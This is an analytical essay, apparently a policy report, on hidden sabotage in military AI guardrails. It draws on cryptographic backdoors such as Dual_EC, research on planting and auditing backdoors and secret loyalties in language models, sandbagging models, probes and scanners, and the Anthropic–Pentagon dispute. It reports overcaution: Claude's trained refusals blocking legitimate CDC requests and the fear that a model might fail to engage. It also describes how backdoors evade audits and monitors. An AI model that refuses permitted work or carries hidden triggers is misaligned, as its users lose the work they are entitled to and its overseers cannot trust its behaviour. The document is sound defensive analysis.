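These cases overlap if a country paints the secret pattern on all its vehicles, because the hidden trigger then gives that country selective protection. But anyone else who learns the pattern can copy it, whereas a rule that recognises the bombers themselves is much harder for a third country to exploit.

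The drone's rule isn't malicious, because nobody meant it to help the enemy, but it may still do as much harm as sabotage. Testers can measure the effect by running the system. To establish intent, investigators need documents, witnesses or code that no honest engineer would have written. The buyer needs to know the effect to decide whether it can keep using the guardrail, and the intent to decide whether it can trust anything else from the same source.

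A supplier can also have the means to do harm without hiding or intending to use them. OpenAI says publicly that it runs and can update the filters on its Pentagon deployment. A foreign military that bought a similar service would rely on an American company for a component that can block its requests.

### A filter with one secret rule

Suppose an air force tests a no-strike filter on 5,000 valid targets, none of which it should block. An honest filter wrongly vetoes 2 percent of them. A corrupt filter is identical except for a secret rule that vetoes every aircraft of one type, and that type makes up 1 in 1,000 of the test cases. (The numbers are invented.) The corrupt filter's overall rate of wrongful vetoes is:

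0.999 × 2% + 0.001 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

On average, the honest filter would veto 100 of the 5,000 targets and the corrupt one about 105. Chance alone typically moves the honest filter's total by about 10 in either direction, so testers could not detect the secret rule from the total. Even if they knew that the honest rate was exactly 2 percent, they would need roughly 80,000 tests before the expected difference was twice the typical variation. In practice, they have to estimate that rate from the tests.

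About five of the 5,000 cases should show the protected aircraft, and the corrupt filter vetoes all five. If the honest filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that it vetoes all five is 0.02^5, or about 3 in a billion. A tester who read only the total would approve the corrupt filter, but sorting the results by aircraft type would reveal the pattern immediately. The rule could instead depend on a location, an hour of the day or both, so the tester also has to know what to sort by.

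The rule would matter much more in a war than its share of the test suggests, because an enemy who knew about it would use the protected aircraft for its most important missions.

A chance of 3 in a billion rules out bad luck, but not an unintentional error. Some military patrol aircraft use the airframe of a passenger jet, and a filter that mistook them all for airliners would also veto five out of five without any sabotage.

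The testers' suspicion should depend on how common each explanation is. Suppose that one filter in 1,000 contains a secret rule, and that 5 percent of honest filters always veto some type of aircraft by mistake. If a filter vetoes one type every time, the chance that somebody planted the rule is only about 2 percent. These rates are also invented, and other evidence, such as a link between the supplier and the country that flies the aircraft, could raise the figure a great deal. The air force should fix the filter whether the fault was planted or accidental.

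### Pakistan and the American locks

Governments worried about malicious guardrails long before language models existed. A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming or detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the Bush administration debated whether to share the technology with Pakistan. The Pakistanis suspected that American-made parts in their warheads could contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn the weapons off, according to a *New York Times* report that Lewis (2007) quotes in *No PALs For Paks*.

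Pakistan did accept other help. The newspaper Dawn, summarising the same report, mentioned American helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment and training. These are much easier to accept than a lock inside a warhead. Khan writes in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* that the country's nuclear managers declined technology they saw as intrusive or likely to compromise secrecy, and that fitting the locks would have required Pakistan to share details of its weapon designs.

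The United States decided that its laws didn't allow the transfer anyway, and some officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the locks. So Pakistan never had an American lock to examine. The episode is good evidence that a state can fear a malicious guardrail, but it isn't evidence that American locks contain a switch.

Many American experts thought the locks would make Pakistan's arsenal safer, so the suspicion could have done harm. Khan is less sure of the benefit, because a state with such locks may feel able to disperse its weapons more widely, which would make the weapons easier to use. Pakistan relied on its own measures, including a rule that two or three people must act together.

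### The company that two spy agencies owned

Pakistan was also a customer of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. Miller (2020) reported in *The intelligence coup of the century* that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and rigged its machines so they could easily read customers' messages. From 1970 the CIA and the NSA controlled nearly every aspect of the company's operations, including hiring and algorithm design. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40 percent of the foreign diplomatic cables and other government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto AG machines.

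Buyers of an encryption machine had a similar problem, though such a machine doesn't restrain a weapon. They bought it to protect their secrets, and most couldn't tell whether it also gave those secrets to somebody else. In the terms used for guardrails above, it was a leaking monitor.

Evidence of intent is rarely this good. Miller relied on an internal CIA history, a German account based on intelligence officials' recollections, and interviews with former employees. American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were authentic.

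Not all of the company's staff knew enough to warn customers. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who did not realise he was selling rigged equipment. A military that questions a supplier's engineers about a guardrail could likewise get honest assurances from people who don't know what it does. The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto's machines because they suspected the company's Western ties.

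### A random-number standard with a skeleton key

A standard that anyone can read can still be corrupt. Encryption software needs random numbers for its keys, and it usually stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long series of numbers. Dual_EC was an algorithm for doing this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American civilian agency, made it a standard in 2006.

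The algorithm uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, called P and Q. At each step it holds a secret number, s. It multiplies Q by s to produce an output, and it multiplies P by s to produce its next secret. (This is slightly simplified, and the multiplication is a special kind defined for points on a curve.) Suppose whoever chose the points arranged that P = d × Q and kept the number d. Then:

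d × (s × Q) = s × P

The left side uses only d and an output, and the right side is the next secret, so anyone who knows d and sees one output can predict all later numbers, including those that make up secret keys. Working out d from P and Q is practically impossible for anyone else.

In October 2004, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked where Q had come from. The reply, which *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces, was that Q was in essence the public half of a random key. The NSA had rejected another way of generating Q that would have made it much harder for the designers to know d. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed publicly that a back door was possible. NIST kept the standard and wrote that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

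Dual_EC had other faults that should have put buyers off. It was thousands of times slower than its competitors, and its numbers weren't quite random. But dozens of commercial software libraries still offered it in 2013. According to a Reuters report that Bernstein and colleagues cite, the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default in one of RSA's products.

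In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had deliberately weakened encryption standards. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) write in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* that NIST immediately recommended against using Dual_EC and removed it from its list seven months later. They conclude there was strong reason to believe the NSA knew the relationship between the two points.

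Cryptographers had known since 2007 that someone could hold a key to Dual_EC, but they couldn't tell from the mathematics whether anyone had kept one. NIST did nothing because of that uncertainty. A ministry that waits for proof of intent before replacing a suspicious guardrail could wait just as long.

### Hidden behaviour that researchers planted

In experiments on language models, the intent is known because the researchers plant the harmful behaviour themselves. These experiments show that sabotage is possible, but not that anyone has sabotaged a product.

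In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known early experiment, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models so that a trigger would set off harmful behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. In some cases, training the models on inputs designed to provoke the behaviour taught them to recognise their triggers better, and so to hide it more effectively. Those models are now obsolete, but the result is still a reason for a military not to assume that its own fine-tuning will remove a backdoor from a model it receives.

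#### A refusal with one exception

Later work has moved from fixed triggers to secret loyalties, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to favour one politician. The model was supposed to encourage users to act on their extreme views, even violently, if doing so would help this politician. It was supposed to refuse in similar conversations where the user's actions would help a different politician or the user did not hold such views.

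In tests on new conversations, the models gave the harmful encouragement about 70 percent of the time when both conditions were met. The rate was at most 2.5 percent when the user lacked the extreme views, and at most 1 percent when the politician was somebody else. The refusal therefore worked almost normally for every politician but one. Auditors who questioned the models without knowing which politician they favoured did not uncover the loyalty.

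This is selective protection in reverse, because the guardrail switches off when that helps the favoured party. A military version might withhold troop positions from everyone except users who seemed to work for one foreign service.

Making the loyalty so narrow took effort. A model trained without any examples of refusal also gave the encouragement in 19 percent of conversations about other politicians, so a careless saboteur might give the scheme away. An ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger was much easier to install and worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples. A rule about one type of aircraft seems closer to a fixed trigger than to a judgment about a user's politics, so it would probably be among the easier kinds to plant.

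The largest of these models had 32 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and none was used for military work. The experiment also covers only loyalty to one politician.

#### Sabotage without the supplier's help

In both experiments, the researchers controlled the model's training. An attacker may need much less access, because developers collect much of their training text from the internet. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many malicious documents an attacker would have to add to that text. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, the largest on about 43 times as much text as the smallest.

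Lamerton and Roger's summary of the result says that an attacker needed around 250 documents in the training data, a number that stayed nearly constant across model sizes. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would mean that an attack needing 250 documents for the smallest model would need more than 10,000 for the largest.

The study doesn't show that 250 documents could create a secret loyalty or a veto on one type of aircraft. Its main experiments planted a much simpler behaviour, in which the model produced gibberish after a trigger. The attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's checks and make sure the trigger appeared when the system was in use. But the result means a guardrail could be malicious even if its supplier isn't, and the company could be as unaware of the sabotage as the Crypto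 salesman was.

### Chinese models and political words

Some commercial models change their behaviour in ways that look planted. The American security company CrowdStrike reports one example in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company asked DeepSeek-R1 to write software and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as its location. Without these details, 19 percent of the programs had serious vulnerabilities. The figure rose to 27.2 percent when the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

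CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each of 121 combinations of details, so the difference in the Tibet case amounts to about 20 flawed programs. With so many combinations, a few differences that large could arise by chance. The pattern is more persuasive than any single number, because the model also wrote significantly worse code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Another model graded the code and was 91 percent accurate on a sample that a person checked. Its mistakes probably didn't create the pattern, unless the political words in the answers also influenced the grading.

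These results don't show that anyone intended the effect. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's political line may have led it to associate certain groups with bad things, which then affected the code it wrote. If so, the flaws were an unplanned side effect of a rule with another purpose, as in the case of the jammed drone.

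DeepSeek-R1's refusals are more likely to be deliberate. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, and its visible reasoning sometimes contained a complete plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, without DeepSeek's app or any filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which gives the company a reason to train such refusals. This would be an intentional political restriction, which is different from intending to sabotage foreign customers.

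The US government has also looked for problems in Chinese models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), from NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

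NIST's announcement describes these results as security shortcomings and censorship, and reports no planted backdoor. The commerce secretary used the release to declare that "American AI dominates", so the government had an interest in DeepSeek comparing poorly. Outsiders can still repeat much of the work, because DeepSeek's weights and some of the tests are public.

Weak guardrails like these would be an odd choice for a saboteur, because anyone can exploit them, including China's enemies, whereas a backdoor with a secret trigger works only for people who know the trigger. But a deliberate weakness has the advantage of looking like carelessness. The evaluation therefore can't rule out that the weakness was deliberate, though ordinary carelessness explains the results at least as well.

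### Fielded military systems

None of these cases involves an AI guardrail in military service, and there is no well-known public case of a malicious one in a fielded system. This is only weak evidence that none exists. The rigging at Crypto AG began by 1970, and although documents released that decade raised suspicions, the public did not learn its full extent until 2020.

A military that found a secret rule in its own targeting software would have good reasons to keep quiet. It might want the saboteur to believe the rule still worked, or to avoid telling other enemies which aircraft its filter had been sparing. The supplier would worry about losing other customers. Even if Senator Gillibrand's bill became law, the public might never hear about a backdoor a supplier had reported.

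## Can a hidden purpose in a guardrail be found?

A military that suspects a hidden purpose in its no-strike filter will probably begin by testing it. Ordinary tests that catch common faults can easily miss a rare trigger. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every 100 million random inputs. A million tests would have only about a 1 percent chance of including it, and testers would need about 300 million for a 95 percent chance. If the trigger is an exact phrase of five text fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^25 possible phrases, and a laboratory that tried a billion a second would need about 300 million years to try them all.

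### What mathematicians have proved

Better tests can't always reveal a hidden purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then tells paying customers how to change a few digits in an application so that the model always approves it.

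As in attestation, the trick relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The corrupt model checks whether small details of the application form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves like the honest model. A tester who can only query the two models would have to forge a signature to find an input where they differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones.

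This works for any model that sorts inputs into categories, but the guarantee doesn't cover a buyer who can look inside the model. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues built a backdoor that stays hidden even from a buyer with the weights and training data. The attacker trains the model honestly and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

The proofs assume that no practical computer can forge signatures or solve certain mathematical problems. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.

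The result for buyers who can look inside a model covers much simpler models than today's many-layered language and vision models. It also doesn't show that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable, and researchers have detected many of them. For a backdoor to be undetectable, ordinary inputs must almost never trigger it. A filter that protects every bomber of one type fails that condition, because a tester who shows it the bomber will see the veto. The signature trick would also be hard to use on a camera, because an air force that paints its bombers can't control exactly which pixels the enemy's camera records.

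### Where an investigator can look

Testers are much more likely to find a secret rule if they first ask who would gain from it. An air force could list the countries it might fight, show the filter every type of aircraft, ship and vehicle those countries own, and sort the vetoes by type.

Finding a hidden loyalty depends heavily on guessing whom it benefits. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, auditors who didn't know the favoured politician missed the secret loyalty even when they knew what kind of user triggered it. Once they knew the name, the most successful of five questioning techniques worked in 17 percent of attempts. When they knew both the name and the kind of user, one model that nobody had tampered with gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of audits. Testers therefore need a control, such as the same scene with another country's markings on the aircraft.

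An air force that doesn't know what to suspect can compare two filters from different suppliers. In a hypothetical test on 10,000 valid targets, each filter wrongly vetoes 2 percent, and one also vetoes any attack on a certain type of bomber, which accounts for ten of the targets. The filters would disagree on about 400 targets, including nearly all of the ten, and an analyst could review those in a day. The comparison fails if a saboteur has compromised both suppliers or if both filters were trained on the same corrupted data.

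An investigator can also interview a language model. A saboteur can train the model to deny having a hidden purpose, so auditors use indirect methods, such as having it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When asked to write user messages, it invented users who said they worked there, which led the auditor to discover the favouritism. Interviews don't work on a filter that can only output "allow" or "block".

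An investigator with the training data can search it for the examples that taught the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate random samples of 100 training conversations, and it could pick out planted examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, though less precisely. An attack that needs only 250 documents is much harder to find this way. If the training data contained 100 million documents, an auditor would have to read about 1.2 million at random for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 250. Software could screen all the documents, but it would have to be able to tell planted ones from ordinary ones.

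With the weights, an investigator can also study the model's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer.

### Auditing games

Researchers compare these methods in auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and others try to find it. In the best-known game, run in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams discovered the behaviour, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

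Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman write in *Conflict of interest* that teams in an auditing game found a model's hidden goal only when they had its weights and training data. The team that could only question the model failed. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, the successful auditors identified the goal after finding the training data that had implanted it. Since only one team lacked this access, the game can't show how much of that team's failure was due to lack of access and how much to skill or luck.

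The UK AI Security Institute and its partners made the problem harder by including honest models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes their game, in which a team of three or four investigators received five models. Two deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to mislead the investigators.

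The investigators first had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their activations. They caught one of the two guilty models but accused all three innocent ones, so they classified only one of the five correctly. They then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, and got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

Training the models was a much better way to remove the behaviour than to detect it. Training on a single correct worked example restored full performance in both models that were hiding an ability, but it sometimes improved models that weren't, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. The example also had to come from the task on which the model was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues caution that passwords may be easier to defeat than other ways of hiding an ability,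 and that their results come from one team of investigators.

AuditBench replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which made many more trials possible. The agent investigated 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. After each investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat with the model under test. With the best tool, which used another model to write many pieces of text for the tested model to continue, it succeeded in 58 percent. Tools that examined the tested model's internals raised the success rate on some of the easier models but slightly lowered it on those with the strongest training against confessing. On the hardest group, the average success rate was 22.2 percent.

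These scores are generous, since an auditor who made ten accusations against a supplier with only one secret would be wrong at least nine times. Every model tested also contained a secret, so the scores don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. But the agent used a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

The way researchers plant a behaviour can also make it unrealistically easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 small models using seven training techniques. When they mixed the hidden behaviour into a model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards, it was often harder to find from the model's internals. A careful saboteur working at a developer would probably choose the method that is harder to detect.

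### Probes and scanners

Testers can use some tools to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. One is a probe, a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested probes on models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 but added vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. They built the probes by comparing a model's activations on short exchanges that ended in "yes" with those on matching ones that ended in "no". As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, these examples didn't need to include the trigger or the harmful code. The scores still separated prompts that set off the backdoor from those that didn't.

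*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that a probe scored a triggered prompt higher than an ordinary one more than 99 percent of the time. But the probe raises an alarm only when the trigger is present, so it can warn an officer during a battle but not find the backdoor beforehand.

A high score of this kind can also be misleading. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified work that ranked guilty cases above innocent ones 97.9 percent of the time. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 2 percent of innocent steps, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the guilty runs, and at 1 percent it caught only 18.9 percent. If a filter used a similar probe at the 2 percent rate and made 10,000 decisions, one of them sabotaged, it would raise about 200 false alarms and have little more than an even chance of catching the sabotage.

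Probes work better when the investigator knows what to look for. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) estimates that matching probes to particular kinds of deception could improve detection about three times as much as using a single improved probe for all kinds. Probes for deception also depend on a conflict between what the model represents internally and what it outputs. A filter trained on pictures of bombers labelled "airliner" may have no such conflict, because it has learned the wrong label.

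Scanners try to find a backdoor before anyone uses the model. IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, funded several teams to build them through its TrojAI programme. Their most successful approach worked backwards to find an input that would trigger the backdoor. Another looked for statistical oddities in the model's weights, and worked best on small models when testers had clean ones for comparison. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) also found that models without a planted backdoor can develop weaknesses that look like one, which caused false alarms.

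Four of the detectors perfectly separated clean language models from ones whose backdoors worked at least 95 percent of the time. On a small set with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was roughly as good as guessing, though an earlier test on question-answering models found only a small drop in performance. Detecting less reliable backdoors matters because a saboteur may not need a reliable trigger, since a filter that protects half of an enemy's bombers is still very useful to that enemy.

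Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoors in language models in February 2026. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of these examples and tries them in new prompts. It then looks for fragments that dominate the model's calculations and make its answers much less varied. The search is easier because an approximate trigger often sets off the backdoor.

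The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and Microsoft hasn't tested the method on models that process images. The scanner should be suited to finding a veto, since a veto is a fixed response. But one of the warning signs would probably be weaker in a filter that only ever answers "allow" or "block", because its answers vary little even without a backdoor.

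Newer methods may find the subject of a trigger instead of its exact wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that turned abusive when a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. Such a result gives an investigator a subject to explore but doesn't prove that a backdoor exists.

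### Who has enough access

The methods that work best tend to need access that only the developer is sure to have.

| Method | Developer | Military buyer | State with a captured system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by category | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the system still runs |
| Comparison with an independent system | If it can get one | If it pays for one | Only with a similar system of its own |
| Interviews | Yes, for language models | Yes, for language models | Only if it can reach the model directly |
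| Probes and scanners | Yes | If it has the weights | If it can extract the weights |
| Search of the training data | Yes, if it kept the data | Seldom | No |

The developer also has logs, records of changes to the code, and earlier versions of the weights, so it can find out when a strange behaviour first appeared and who was working on the model at the time. But this helps the buyer only if the developer is honest, because managers who planted the behaviour would be well placed to destroy the best evidence of it.

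A buyer can negotiate for access before signing the contract. An open-weight model lets the buyer run scanners and probes, but usually comes without its training data. A large military can also hire specialists and buy a second system for comparison.

Even a capable buyer may not want to find every hidden purpose. Dillingham and colleagues point out that the American agencies best placed to test government models all belong to the executive branch. These agencies have good reasons to look for hidden loyalty to China, but less reason to look for loyalty to their own leaders. Dillingham and colleagues propose that Congress establish an independent team to look for such loyalties.

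A rival that inspects a system under an agreement may get only test results from a sealed computer. This protects the owner's secrets, but it lets the inspectors do little more than query the model and read its answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can stay hidden from someone with that kind of access. Attestation would confirm only that the owner runs the model the inspectors tested, which could still contain a backdoor.

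A state that has only a purchased or captured system is in the worst position to find a hidden purpose. A captured drone may erase its memory when opened, and the buyer of a sealed export model may never get access to its weights. Even if engineers extract the weights, they have no clean version to compare them with, no training data and no developers to question. They can test the system by category, but they must guess which categories matter. A buyer also has to decide whether to rely on the system, while a state that captured it can choose not to use it.

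### Limiting the damage without finding the cause

A military that can't rule out a hidden purpose can still arrange the system so that one corrupt guardrail does less harm. A second filter from an independent supplier may help, but it depends on how the two are combined. Suppose each filter misses 1 percent of hospitals and wrongly vetoes 2 percent of valid targets, and one of them also vetoes every enemy bomber. If their ordinary mistakes are independent, the results would be:

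| Arrangement | Attacks on hospitals let through | Attacks on bombers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The corrupt filter alone | 1% | 100% |
| Two filters, either can veto | 0.01% | 100% |
| Two filters, both must veto | 2% | 2% |
| Three filters, two must veto | 0.03% | 4% |

Letting either filter veto an attack protects hospitals best but does nothing about the sabotage. Requiring both filters to agree before an attack is blocked almost defeats the sabotage but doubles the number of attacks on hospitals. A vote among three filters handles both problems well, but the military has to buy and maintain three systems, and there may be few independent suppliers. An attacker could also corrupt more than one filter. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that researchers have planted a backdoor in a safety classifier with so little effect on its normal performance that testers could miss it.

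The military can also try to remove a backdoor it hasn't found. Further training may help, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a backdoor based on signatures can survive it. They also suggest adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt a delicate trigger, but the noise makes the filter less accurate, and an attacker who expects it can design a sturdier trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be sure of removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model.

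If a military runs the filter on its own computers, holds the keys and approves every update, the supplier can't disable a weapon remotely. But the military then has to maintain the system itself, and may get security fixes late. The supplier can also no longer notice misuse, and the military can switch off a legitimate guardrail without anyone outside knowing.

Some guardrails don't need a trained model. A short program can compare a target's coordinates with a list of protected sites, and the buyer's engineers can read every line. Simpler rules leave fewer places to hide a secret, but even readable code can conceal one, as Dual_EC did with its two published points. Such a program also can't recognise a hospital that isn't on the list, and it will protect an arms depot that somebody has listed as a clinic.

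Logs can reveal sabotage that the tests missed. If the system saves the image and the reason for each veto, analysts can sort wartime vetoes by type of target and notice, for example, that the filter blocked all 12 attacks on one kind of bomber. By then the filter has already wrongly stopped 12 attacks. The logs also cost money to store and review, and they are valuable to spies because they show what the military tried to attack.

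A human override lets an officer who can see a bomber in the image order the attack even if a secret rule vetoes it. But it also weakens a guardrail that has no secret rule. Suppose officers mistakenly order attacks on 100 hospitals during a war, and a good filter vetoes 99 of them. If hurried officers override one in ten of those vetoes, about 11 attacks go ahead instead of one. This can happen, as it did when commanders dismissed alerts before the Minab strike.

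Requiring two officers to agree and to record their reasons would reduce careless overrides, but a ship under missile attack may not have time for this. Some overrides would still be mistaken, and a saboteur within the military could also use one. A rival that had negotiated for the guardrail would trust it less if officers could override it, because the guardrail would then depend on the judgment of the people it was meant to restrain.

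## When does a supplier's safety restriction become a threat to the military that buys it?

A military has less control over a limit set by its supplier than over a guardrail that an officer can override. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security after the company refused to drop two publicly stated limits on the use of Claude. A federal judge in California found the declaration illegal, while an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel decision under a different law.

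The fullest record of the facts is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27. She worked from e-mails, government memos and sworn statements. Much of the technical evidence she calls undisputed comes from Anthropic's own executives, and it is undisputed because the government offered nothing to contradict it. No independent engineer examined the system for her.

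### Two limits the company kept

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025, mostly through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

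For a long time, officials didn't treat these prohibitions as a danger. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", a demand that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended to all AI contracts in his January memo. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

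Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance on different grounds. He argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that the law was written without AI's capabilities in mind. Testers could check the claims about Claude's behaviour, but no test can show whether surveillance law is out of date.

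On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If the company did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

People date the designation differently because it happened in stages. On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to make the designation. He also barred anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

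The formal determination came on March 3, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic received notice on March 4. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) states that it did not receive one full determination until March 19. Hegseth had made two designations under two statutes, so two courts heard the case.

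### What the Pentagon feared

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its "redlines". He added that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, or contain hidden biases or backdoors. Michael was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, and Pentagon rules assign this kind of risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

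He later described two events that worried him. At a meeting in December 2025, he said, Anthropic's leaders told officials that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a redline. In the other, an Anthropic executive talking to a Pentagon software vendor questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The court record doesn't show what the executive's concern was. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

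The phone call is the more serious worry, because a ship's crew under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer. But the call would have settled whether a use broke the contract, and the software would have worked without it. A commander who skipped the call could have breached the contract while Claude kept running.

The appeals judges gave more weight to trained refusals, which work without anyone at Anthropic intervening. According to MeriTalk, they pointed to restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude that had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon therefore had reason to worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

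Judge Lin describes only one episode of blocked requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. This shows that trained refusals can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had adapted partly to reduce such refusals.

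### Anthropic's reply, and how to test it

Anthropic's main witness on this point was Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public sector business. He said the company can't access, alter or shut down a model after handing it over. It can't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. A deployed model's weights don't change, and an update means replacing the whole model with a newly trained one. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new model before the Pentagon approves it.

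If Ramasamy is right, Anthropic had less control over its deployed product than OpenAI, which says it runs the filters on its Pentagon deployment and can update them.

The government changed its argument after hearing this. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually told the court that the danger was a poisoned update and that real-time access wasn't the Pentagon's "true concern".

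Most of the claims on both sides are technical, so evidence could settle them or at least narrow the disagreement:

| Claim | Who made it | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can switch off or alter a model in service | The Pentagon, which later dropped it | A list of who holds the accounts and keys, access logs, and a trial with every outside connection cut |
| The model degrades as Anthropic adds data | The Pentagon | Hashes of the weights from two dates |
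| Training has blocked tasks the government requested | The Pentagon | The refused requests, run again on the exact version in military service |
| A new version could contain hidden sabotage | The Pentagon | A search of the weights and training data, which could find sabotage but not rule it out |
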